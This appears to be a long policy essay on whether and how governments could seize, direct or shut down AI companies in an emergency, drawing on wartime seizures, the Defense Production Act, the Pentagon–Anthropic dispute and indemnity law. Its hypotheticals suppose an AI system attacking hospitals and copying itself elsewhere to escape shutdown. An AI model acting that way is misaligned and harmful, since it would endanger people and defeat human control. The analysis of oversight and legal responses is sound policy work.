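Lower courts can act within days, but their rulings do not always take effect. The trade court ruled against the tariffs on 28 May 2025, but importers kept paying them for almost nine more months because judges paused the rulings during the appeals. Verdict's *Tariffs to get "a lot more complicated" following Supreme Court strike down* cites an estimate that the government had collected $130 billion. Officials can refund a tariff, but a small AI company might not survive a nine-month shutdown.

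There may also be no lawsuit. A company that depends on government contracts might comply quietly, and its customers might never learn why the service had stopped. The courts could rule on the president's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because the mill owners sued. A shutdown law could require officials to file every order with a court within a day, so that a judge would examine it even if the company did not object.

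## Wartime control of private industry and the case of AI companies

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman announced that he was seizing most of the country's steel mills. Two steel companies challenged the seizure in court, and their case produced the test that American courts still use when a president claims power that Congress has not given him. In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the same war, against the AI company Anthropic.

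### Four kinds of control

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The compensation owed depends on how much control the government takes.

| Kind of control | What the government does | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Moves its own order ahead of a company's other customers | The company's usual price |
| Compelled production | Makes a company accept a contract that it does not want | A fair price, which a court can review |
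| Government management | Runs a company that private shareholders still own | Rent or the company's normal income, plus losses that the government causes |
| Ownership | Takes the company itself | Its full market value at the time |

People who lose out indirectly when the government takes property usually get no compensation. In 1918 the government took a steel company's whole output for the year, so a customer lost a contract for cheap steel plate. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A hospital that lost its AI service because the military needed the computing capacity would probably not be compensated either.

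Owners have a stronger claim to compensation when the government runs their business. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years and used it only for its own personnel. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim compensation for lost customers as well as rent. An AI company's customers could move to a rival within days, so even a short takeover might be expensive for the government. If the government took ownership, a court would also have to decide whether to value the company before or after the public learned that its model was dangerous.

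### Railroads and telephones in the First World War

By December 1917, loaded freight cars had jammed the rail yards near the eastern ports. President Wilson took over the railroads on 28 December under a 1916 army funding law that let the president take control of transport in wartime. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran them as one system, sharing cars among rival lines and cutting duplicate passenger trains.

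The Federal Control Act of March 1918 promised each railroad its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917, and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of the ratification of peace. Rail unions wanted the government to buy the railroads instead. Congress refused, and the Transportation Act of 1920 returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920, almost 16 months after the fighting ended. By most estimates the government had lost more than $1 billion. The owners got their property back largely because Congress had set the compensation and a deadline for return during the war.

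Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph systems on 1 August 1918, under a joint resolution that Congress had passed two weeks earlier. He put them under Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the government to own them. Burleson raised telephone rates, and South Dakota sued. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so and declined to examine the president's judgement that the takeover was necessary. The higher rates were unpopular, and Congress returned the systems to their owners at the end of July 1919.

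### Plant seizures in the Second World War

In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, President Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to reopen an aircraft plant in California that strikers had closed. No statute clearly allowed this. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 later gave him authority to seize plants and mines that could make goods for the war, and required the government to return them within 60 days after normal production resumed.

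The Act did not settle what counted as a war plant. In April 1944 Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company, refused a government order to extend its union contract. Soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. The government soon returned the business, but in December it sent the Army into Ward's properties in seven cities. The Army struggled to run the business because Ward's managers refused to cooperate. In January 1945 a federal judge ruled that the Act did not cover a retailer. An appeals court disagreed by two to one in June, and the Army handed the property back in October, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

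The owners of seized businesses could claim even small losses. The government raised wages while it ran the nation's coal mines in 1943. The Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that the government had to pay one company, Pewee Coal, $2,241.26 for the resulting loss.

### Truman's steel seizure and Jackson's categories

Truman feared that a steel strike would cut off weapons for Korea. He ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. Truman did not rely on any statute. He chose not to use the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which would have let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. Congress had rejected a seizure power when it wrote that Act. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and asked it to act if it disagreed, but it took no action.

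On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that he had no authority. The union then struck for 53 days. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority, and his separate opinion became the most influential part of the case. He sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has all his own powers and all those that Congress can give him. The act fails only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power, and anyone who challenges it faces a heavy burden.
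2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the act. The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. Congress's silence may in practice invite him to act. Jackson thought the result would depend on events more than on abstract theory.
3. The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject, and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress could not legislate on the matter.

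Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, because Congress had passed several laws for getting goods in an emergency and Truman had followed none of them. He also compared Weimar Germany, France and Britain and concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. Rossiter had reached much the same conclusion four years earlier.

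Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, applies the "lowest ebb" passage to AI. He argues that the president cannot make companies submit models for vetting before release, because Congress has held many hearings on AI since 2022 and has chosen not to legislate. His conclusion may be right, but congressional silence alone would put the president in Jackson's twilight zone. To show that Congress had decided against vetting, Frazier would need evidence like its 1947 rejection of a seizure power, and a bill still in committee does not count as a rejection.

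A 2023 New Republic column argued that the steel case did not protect AI companies because they, unlike steel mills, could threaten the state. It proposed that the president put nonvoting government directors on their boards for a year, with full access to documents. That would be much milder than Truman's seizure, but Jackson's categories depend mainly on what Congress has done, and an industry's danger matters little if Congress has already chosen another way to deal with it. The column also suggested that in a true emergency a president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied the chief justice in 1861, but a company would then have no legal protection.

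### The Defense Production Act

Congress let four of the Defense Production Act's original seven titles lapse in 1953. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, some of these covered wage ceilings, labour disputes and consumer credit. Another, Title II, had let the president requisition property. A president who seized an AI laboratory today would therefore be using a power that Congress once granted and then let lapse, which would make it easier to argue that the seizure falls into Jackson's "lowest ebb" category.

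Three titles remain, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them first. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met without serious disruption to that market.
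- Title III lets him offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase supply.
- Title VII contains definitions and powers to collect information. It also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government, which President Trump used for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

"National defense" is now interpreted broadly. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a Cato Institute essay, objects that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general economic tool. Biden used it for clean energy, and Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) records Trump's use of it for petroleum.

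The Act has always had an expiry date. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the autumn of 2025. The earlier lapse covered the whole Gulf War, so President George H. W. Bush had to rely on other statutes for priority orders. One was the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory defence order.

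Recent renewals of the Defense Production Act have been short. Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and then to 30 September. A draft for a stopgap spending law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December 2026, and Trump signed the law on 2 September, as Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports. A few sections of the act never expire, including one that protects companies from being sued for obeying an order.

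A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April to renew the Act until 2031 and to allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president can declare a national emergency alone, so he would often need to sign only one more document to meet this seemingly stricter requirement.

### What the Act can compel from an AI developer

Lawyers agree that the government can demand priority access to an AI service that a company already sells. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power well established and the rest largely untested. He thinks the government's case weakens as its demands move further from the company's existing product.

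If officials wanted the same model without the company's contractual limits on its use, they could argue that they were changing only the terms of sale. The Act supports this argument by letting the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The company could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government.

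An order to retrain the model and remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the retrained model looks like a new product. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The major questions doctrine, which three justices applied to Trump's tariffs, could also count against such a broad claim of power. Rozenshtein compares a retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to require. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. Forced retraining might also violate the company's free speech rights if courts treat its training choices as expression, which is unsettled.

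A company that refuses an order risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a quick ruling. The threat of an order may therefore be enough to change what the company does.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred using its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

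On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reported threats to use the Defense Production Act to obtain the software anyway or to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein found it hard to see how the company could be both essential and a danger. The Pentagon could answer that a valuable supplier may also be unreliable, but that would be a better reason to replace the supplier than to force it to continue.

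Anthropic did not agree, and that Friday the government announced the designation. According to the legal website Lawfare, it had apparently dropped the other threat. The government set a six-month transition during which Anthropic would keep serving the military. It issued no order under the Act, so no court has ruled on what the Act can compel from an AI developer.

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, explains that Congress wrote them to protect military systems from enemy sabotage and that no US company had publicly received such a label before. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable systems during operations. It denied punishing the company for its views. Anthropic argued that the government was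 retaliating against its speech on AI safety and had given it no chance to respond. It sued in two courts because each statute required a separate challenge.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and in August she ruled it unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model.

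The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, refusing to pause it in April and upholding it by two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the department thought the contract allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority did not require evidence of malice. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest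 and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts were interpreting different statutes, so both rulings can stand. But Lin examined the officials' motives, while the majority in Washington mostly asked whether the officials had enough evidence. The majority's approach is closer to how courts have treated claims of military necessity. The Pentagon has a fair point that no customer should have to keep buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the designation also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

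Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, complaining that Hegseth announced the decision four days before he signed the formal determination, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s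 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force unless the court overturns it.

The government used national security law in a dispute over contract terms and never claimed that an AI system was out of control. A statute that let the same department take over an AI company in an emergency would therefore give it far more leverage in the next negotiation.

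### Whether a laboratory is like a steel mill

A steel mill keeps making steel after a government takeover because its furnaces stay in place, and in the 1952 seizure the managers stayed too. An AI laboratory is much harder to take over because its value depends on three things that officials cannot secure by occupying a building.

An AI model's weights are files, and copies may be running at a cloud provider, with a licensed customer or on a thief's computer. Seizing the company may therefore not secure every copy. Copying also makes a seizure harder to undo, because a government could return a laboratory and keep a copy of its model, which Wilson could not do with the railroads.

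If the government took control of an AI company, its staff could leave, because the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude would prevent the government from forcing engineers to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Few other people could do the engineers' work, and some of those who left might go to a rival or another country. The Army had trouble with Montgomery Ward's managers when it ran that company, which was a much simpler business.

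Laboratories also rent much of their computing power. Officials who took over a laboratory might still have to issue orders to the company that owned the servers, and if those servers were abroad, they would need another government's help. In some cases, ordering the server owner to act would be quicker than taking over the laboratory.

Truman wanted the steel mills to keep running, but in an acute AI emergency a government would usually want a system to stop, which takes far less skill and cooperation. There is a wartime precedent for ordering a shutdown. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to copper mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation, because the government had never taken possession of the mines.

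The board relied on a power to allocate materials that is worded much like the allocation clause in the Defense Production Act. A government lawyer could argue that this clause lets the president allocate computing away from a dangerous model. But the Act exists mainly to get goods to the military, and after the tariff ruling the Supreme Court might require clearer wording before letting a president shut down an AI service. Officials should not rely on this argument in an emergency.

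Shutting down the system may also not be enough, because it may have copied itself elsewhere. Officials would then need engineers who can read its logs and find the copies. If the government took over the company against its will, it could end up with nobody who knew where else the model was running.

### The case for and against state control

The strongest reason for state control is that a company chooses how much risk to take while outsiders bear much of the harm, as Hugging Face did in July. A company that stops a valuable system alone may lose ground to its rivals, whereas a government can order all of them to stop. A government can also direct cloud providers, telephone networks and power companies at the same time, much as McAdoo made competing railroads share freight cars. Without state control, a few unelected executives might control the most capable AI in a crisis.

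The objections mostly concern what officials would do with control and how well they would use it. Officials know less about the systems than company staff do. They may also want the models for their own purposes, at worst for an AI-enabled coup. Companies might hide accidents if they could lose their business by reporting one. The former officials similarly warned that no company can keep its safety promises if the Pentagon can apply its label over any safeguard it dislikes. Penalties for concealment would help, but investigators would first have to discover what a company had hidden.

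Both sets of reasons support narrow control better than broad control. A government needs the power to stop a particular system and to command help from the companies that supply that system with computing and electricity. Running the whole laboratory seems justified only when the owners refuse to help or cannot act, for example if they forbid their engineers to trace copies of the system that are attacking hospitals. Government ownership would not help in the first hours or days, since lawyers could argue for years about the price.

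If a government ever has to run an AI laboratory, the railroad statute is a better model than Truman's order, because Congress set the compensation and a deadline for returning the railroads. After the telephone takeover, Wilson gave the system to an official who had long wanted the government to own it. To avoid a similar conflict of interest, a law for AI could bar any department that buys a company's models, or wants to, from managing that company.

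## Approval after the fact by ratification and acts of indemnity

President Wilson had statutory authority when he took over the railroads. An official without it can still act and then ask the legislature for approval. The legislature may ratify the action, which makes it valid as though the official had held the authority from the start. Or it may pass an act of indemnity, which frees the official from liability without making the action lawful.

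Suppose an official shuts down a data centre for a week without legal authority, and the owner sues. If the legislature ratifies the shutdown, the owner can no longer claim that it was illegal, though a constitution might still require compensation. If the legislature passes an act of indemnity instead, it can bar the lawsuit, or let it proceed and pay any damages from public funds. In *Indemnity Act of 1863*, Randall (1922) called officials "indemnified" only if the government paid the damages they owed, and "immunized" if the suit was barred.

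A pardon comes from the executive and removes only criminal punishment, so the owner could still sue. Some officials also have immunity before they act. In the US, qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. According to *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition*, this immunity now covers everyone except the plainly incompetent and those who knowingly break the law. An official who openly admitted that a shutdown was illegal, as Gross recommends, might lose this protection.

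| | Who grants it, and when | Is the act lawful? | Can the victim recover damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Legislature, afterwards | Yes, from the start | Usually not |
| Indemnity that bars lawsuits | Legislature, afterwards | No | No |
| Indemnity that pays damages | Legislature, afterwards | No | Yes, from public funds |
| Pardon | Executive, afterwards | No | Yes, from the official |
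| Immunity in advance | Legislature or courts, beforehand | Not necessarily | Usually not |

A legislature can ratify only what it could have authorised beforehand, so it could not approve a shutdown that the constitution forbids. It also cannot normally punish people retroactively. If an owner refused to obey an unauthorised shutdown order, a later vote could clear the official who issued it but could not turn the refusal into a crime.

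### Jefferson's officer and Captain Little

In 1810 John Colvin asked former president Thomas Jefferson whether high officers must sometimes act beyond the law. Jefferson answered in *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin* that obeying written law is a high duty but not the highest, because a country that perished through strict obedience would lose its laws too. He did not claim that the constitution gave officers this power. He said they had to act at their own peril and rely on the country's justice afterwards. He excluded petty duties and cases where there was time to follow the law.

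Jefferson also thought the public should judge an officer by what the officer knew at the time. His example was General James Wilkinson, who arrested people in New Orleans over a suspected conspiracy led by Aaron Burr, a former vice president, and sent them to Washington although they had a right to be tried locally. Wilkinson expected a British fleet that never came, and Jefferson excused him because he could act only on the information he had. The principle is fair, but Wilkinson was a bad example because he had been involved in Burr's plans himself and had altered a letter that he supplied as evidence. A government that judges an official by what the official knew may have to rely on that official's own account.

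Jefferson extended his principle to a hypothetical purchase of Florida. He thought a president should probably wait if Congress could approve the money within three weeks, but should buy first and seek approval afterward if one hostile member could delay the vote until the chance had gone. This is much harder to defend than Wilkinson's arrests, because a chance to buy land cheaply is not an emergency and delaying a bill is part of a legislator's job.

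The courts of the time took a strict view of officers who acted beyond the law. Captain George Little seized a Danish ship on the president's orders, and in *Little v. Barreme* the Supreme Court upheld $8,504 in damages against him. Chief Justice Marshall admitted that he had first thought the orders should excuse Little from damages, but his colleagues persuaded him otherwise.

In January 1807, seven years after the capture, Congress passed an act that paid Little's damages, interest and charges from the Treasury (U.S. Congress, *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*). Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, found that such payments were fairly routine before the Civil War. Courts could therefore rule plainly on whether an officer had broken the law and leave Congress to decide whether the officer deserved help.

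This is the most attractive form of the arrangement. The ship's owner was paid, the captain did not bear the final loss, and the court's ruling still made the law clear to other captains. The risk of personal liability also gave subordinates a reason to question orders. Legal History Blog's *Donahue on Officers at Common Law* (2025) describes a forthcoming article on how early American officers were personally liable for carrying out duties that the law defined. A police officer who might have to pay for an illegal shutdown would want to see the evidence first. But Congress now rarely passes acts for individuals. Congressional Research Service's *Procedural Analysis of Private Laws Enacted* counts 170 private laws of all kinds from 1986 to 2015.

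### Lincoln in 1861

The Civil War began in April 1861 while Congress was out of session. Lincoln called up 75,000 militia, blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, and let commanders hold people without bringing them before a judge. On 15 April he summoned Congress to meet on 4 July, 80 days later.

When Congress met, Lincoln's *July 4th Message to Congress* defended these acts in two ways. He said he had enlarged the forces, "whether strictly legal or not," because the public demanded it and necessity required it, and had trusted Congress to ratify this. He defended the detentions as lawful and did not ask forgiveness for them. The Constitution lets the government suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, during a rebellion, but does not say who decides. Chief Justice Roger Taney had ruled in May that only Congress could. Lincoln replied that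 the danger could not be left to run its course until Congress assembled, which the rebels might have prevented. He also asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted to save that one from violation, but he denied that he had violated any.

Lincoln's argument that Congress could not be assembled in time is strong for his actions in April but weaker for those in June, because he himself chose to convene it in July. An official who claims there was no time to consult the legislature should have to explain why it did not meet sooner.

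On 6 August 1861, the last day of the session, Congress approved Lincoln's orders on the army, navy, militia and volunteers as if it had expressly authorised them in advance. By then the armies had fought the first major battle of the war, and refusing approval would have cast doubt on the legal basis of the Union's forces. The act did not mention the detentions, which Congress left unresolved for another 19 months.

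In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the owners of ships captured under the blockade argued that Lincoln had no power to seize them before Congress recognised the war in July 1861. The Supreme Court upheld the captures five to four. Justice Robert Grier held that the president had to meet an attack without waiting for Congress, and added that if he had needed its authority, Congress's August vote had cured the defect. The dissenters objected that Congress could not create a war retroactively at the expense of people who had already lost their property. Because Grier thought the president had the power anyway, the case is weaker support for ratification than it first appears.

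### The Indemnity Act of 1863

People the government had detained soon began suing officials. Randall describes how Pierce Butler of Philadelphia, held for about a month on suspicion of having a Confederate commission, sued the former secretary of war, Simon Cameron. Congress responded with an act of 3 March 1863, which authorised the president to suspend habeas corpus and made his orders a defence in any court to suits or prosecutions over arrests and seizures. It also barred suits begun more than two years after the act in question.

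The debate fell short of the calm public judgement that Jefferson had imagined. Senators opposed to the bill talked through the night. At about five in the morning the presiding officer unexpectedly called a voice vote, declared the bill passed and refused to reconsider it. Thaddeus Stevens, who wrote the indemnity clause in the House bill, did not believe that the president had the power to suspend habeas corpus. He thought officials needed an indemnity because the detentions had been illegal.

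State courts often ignored the act. By September 1865 about 3,000 suits were pending against Union officers in Kentucky, where prosecutors charged one officer with horse stealing for taking horses to chase guerrillas. Some protection was reasonable, since hostile local juries could ruin people for following wartime orders. Congress strengthened the act in 1866, extending it to spoken orders and making state judges who defied it liable for damages.

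In the same year Congress considered letting victims win damages that the government would pay. Opponents said that this would cost too much, that juries would be generous with public money, and that officials and victims might collude to share awards. Randall thought the act's most serious fault was probably its failure to preserve a remedy. Lambdin Milligan, whose death sentence the Supreme Court had overturned, later sued the officers who had held him. He won, but the two-year limit excluded most of his claim, and the jury awarded him five dollars.

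In *Mitchell v. Clark* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld the two-year limit and said that Congress could validate afterwards whatever it could have authorised before. Justice Stephen Field dissented, accepting that Congress could protect officials who invaded private rights under pressing necessity but denying that it could take away a citizen's claim to compensation. If a legislature applied this distinction to an AI shutdown, it could protect the official who cut the power and still compensate a clinic that lost its patient records.

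### British indemnity acts

The English jurist A. V. Dicey, in his *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), thought that ministers facing invasion or riot should break the law if they had to and rely on Parliament to pass an act of indemnity. He called such acts the supreme proof of Parliament's power, because they legalise illegality. Officials could not know beforehand whether Parliament would help them or whether the act would cover cruelty or spite, and he expected this uncertainty to restrain them.

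His own history casts doubt on this. For about a century before 1828, Parliament passed an indemnity act almost every year for people who had taken public office without first receiving communion in the Church of England, which the law required. These acts were humane, but they also show that forgiving violations every year can make a rule almost meaningless while it remains law.

In October 1865, Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, declared martial law to put down a rebellion at Morant Bay, and his forces killed more than 400 people. The island's legislature then indemnified the officials involved, including Eyre, who as governor gave the act the assent it needed to become law. Alexander Phillips sued him in England for assault and false imprisonment. In *Phillips v. Eyre* (1870), the English court held that the Jamaican act defeated the claim, and rejected the objection that Eyre had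 helped to make the law that protected him. Since most Jamaicans had no vote, the act can't seriously be called the public's decision on whether to forgive him.

Britain's Indemnity Act of 1920 was fairer to victims. It barred most lawsuits over officials' good-faith acts for the war effort, but it let people claim compensation for direct losses to their property or business. Months earlier, the House of Lords had ruled that the government owed compensation to the owners of a hotel it had taken over. The Act's compensation scheme did not cover loss of liberty, such as wrongful detention by officials.

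### Immunity for interrogators

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA and the US military used harsh interrogation methods on terrorism suspects, including waterboarding by the CIA. The Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 gave interrogators a defence if officials had authorised their methods and an ordinary sensible person would not have known that they were unlawful. The Military Commissions Act of October 2006 extended this defence back to September 2001. It also retroactively narrowed the offence of war crimes and barred many detainees from suing over their treatment.

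Neither the interrogators nor the government had admitted breaking the law, because government lawyers had advised that the methods were legal. The public could not judge what had happened either, and only a few members of Congress knew the details in 2005. That November, weeks before Congress passed the first act, the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations. The public learned of this two years later. A Senate committee did not publish a detailed summary of the CIA programme until December 2014.

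Interrogators who relied on official legal advice had some case for protection. But Congress could have required a full report before granting it, and could have preserved the victims' claims against the government. An official who secretly ordered an AI company to shut down a model could escape judgement in a similar way, particularly if the company preferred to keep quiet. For approval after the fact to work, a legislature would have to refuse indemnity until the official had published the order and preserved the evidence.

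In all these cases the legislature eventually protected the officials. The threat of refusal may still deter some officials from acting, and historians rarely hear of them. But approval is weak evidence that an act was justified, because the executive often controls the legislature's majority and legislators usually vote when the act is hard to undo.

### An official who can cut the power

The rule should discourage reckless officials without stopping careful ones. Suppose an official believes an AI system in a data centre is attacking hospitals. Using invented numbers, cutting the power would cost the centre's customers $20 million and, if she is right, prevent $100 million of harm. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if she has more than a 20% chance of being right.

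But the official also considers what will happen to her. Suppose that stopping a real attack is worth as much to her as $1 million of her own money, counting her conscience and reputation. If she cuts the power illegally, she faces a personal penalty unless the legislature indemnifies her. Let *r* be her expected penalty in millions of dollars if she is right, and *w* her expected penalty if she is wrong. If *r* is below 1, she will act only if her chance of being right is above *w* ÷ (1 − *r* + *w*). The table gives this minimum chance.

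| Personal penalty | No indemnity | Indemnity for 90% who are right and 50% who are wrong | Indemnity for 95% either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| $1 million | Never, unless certain | 36% | 5% |
| $5 million | Never | 83% | 25% |

In the middle cell, at a 36% chance of being right, her expected gain is $360,000. Her expected penalty is 36% × 10% × $1 million plus 64% × 50% × $1 million, or $356,000, so she would be barely willing to act. That threshold is too cautious, since the public would want her to act at any chance above 20%. With the same penalty but near-automatic indemnity, she would be willing to cut the power at a 6% chance of being right, which would usually do more harm than good.

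Fear of blame for doing nothing would make her more willing to act. If preventing a real attack were worth $5 million to her, because the press would otherwise destroy her career, her threshold would fall from 36% to about 9%. The public's own threshold may also be too low. If each illegal act did $10 million of harm by making the next one easier, she should need a 30% chance of a real attack before acting.

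Legislators can hardly choose a penalty that gets all this right. Jefferson's idea of judging officers by what they knew offers a way round the problem. If the legislature indemnified her whenever her evidence justified at least a 20% chance, and refused otherwise, any penalty of $200,000 or more would give her the right incentive, because her indemnity would not depend on luck. In practice legislators will judge the evidence imperfectly, and they will know what happened after she acted. She could help them by recording her reasons beforehand and having someone else keep the record.

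### An engineer who acts alone

Now suppose a night engineer at the data centre sees the attack in the logs, and her managers refuse to stop it. She can cut the power herself, but in the US, deliberately disabling a computer without permission can be a federal crime, and her employer could dismiss and sue her. Courts have sometimes excused people who destroyed property to avert a public disaster. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's supreme court held that a San Francisco official was not liable for blowing up a house to stop a fire. But a company could argue that its engineer had panicked over a false alarm.

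Corporate indemnity is unlikely to help her. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains that Delaware, where many American companies are registered, lets companies indemnify directors and officers who acted in good faith, in the company's interests and with no reasonable cause to think their conduct unlawful. The statute also applies to ordinary employees, but a company has little reason to pay the costs of an employee who defied it. A legislature could still indemnify her, though it may feel less obliged to protect a private employee than its own official.

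Suppose she is certain to lose her job, which would cost her $300,000, and also faces a $1 million penalty. The legislature has a 50% chance of indemnifying her against the penalty if she is right and a 10% chance if she is wrong. She would then act only if she were at least 86% sure that she was right, even if she cared about the hospitals as much as the official does.

The engineer may well be that sure, because she can read the logs. She might also be able to stop the one harmful system without cutting power to every customer, so a mistake would do far less damage. The person best placed to act well may therefore have the strongest personal reason not to act. If she does not dare to act, she could still send the evidence to the official. An official who was 30% sure would have hesitated, because that is below the 36% threshold, but might be 90% sure after reading the logs.

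## Public trust and compliance when the threat is invisible or disputed

An official who cuts the power to a data centre needs only a few people to obey her, but many more will lose a service they rely on. Most of them will never see the logs behind her decision. If they decide she invented the danger, they can press the legislature to refuse to indemnify her, and engineers may be slower to help the next official who calls.

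### Whose compliance matters

A pandemic lockdown works only if millions of people change their daily behaviour. To stop a model that runs in one company's data centres, a government needs a few firms to obey and nearly everyone else to tolerate the intervention.

| Group | What a shutdown needs from them | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The operator and its engineers | Stop the model and hand over the logs | Officials must turn to its suppliers |
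| Cloud, network and power companies | Cut off the machines | The system keeps running |
| Hospitals, businesses and other users | Put up with losing the service | They press the government to restore it |
| Opposition politicians | Accept for now that the danger is real | The order becomes a party dispute and may fail at the first vote |
| People with their own copies | Delete them | The danger continues |

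People who hold their own copies of a model can make a shutdown as hard to enforce as a lockdown. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 1 December 2026 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, a large model that anyone can download and run. Suppose that 10,000 people held copies of a model like this and a government ordered them to delete it because it had proved dangerous. If 95% obeyed, 500 copies would remain. A lockdown with 95% compliance would be very successful, since each person who stays at home slows the epidemic a little, but one remaining copy of a model might be enough to continue an attack.

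### Trust and obedience in the pandemic

Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov (2020) tested whether trust made Europeans more likely to stay at home, using earlier regional surveys of trust in politicians and Google's data on people's movements. After governments announced lockdowns in March 2020, people in high-trust regions cut non-essential trips significantly more than people in low-trust regions, and stricter rules widened the gap. Comparing each region with itself before and after the announcements removes fixed differences between regions. But trust was not assigned at random, and high-trust regions may also have had more people who could work from home, so the result is a correlation that trust probably explains in part.

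Trust in government can also make people less careful. Catherine Wong and Olivia Jensen (2020) found that it led some people in Singapore to underestimate their own risk.

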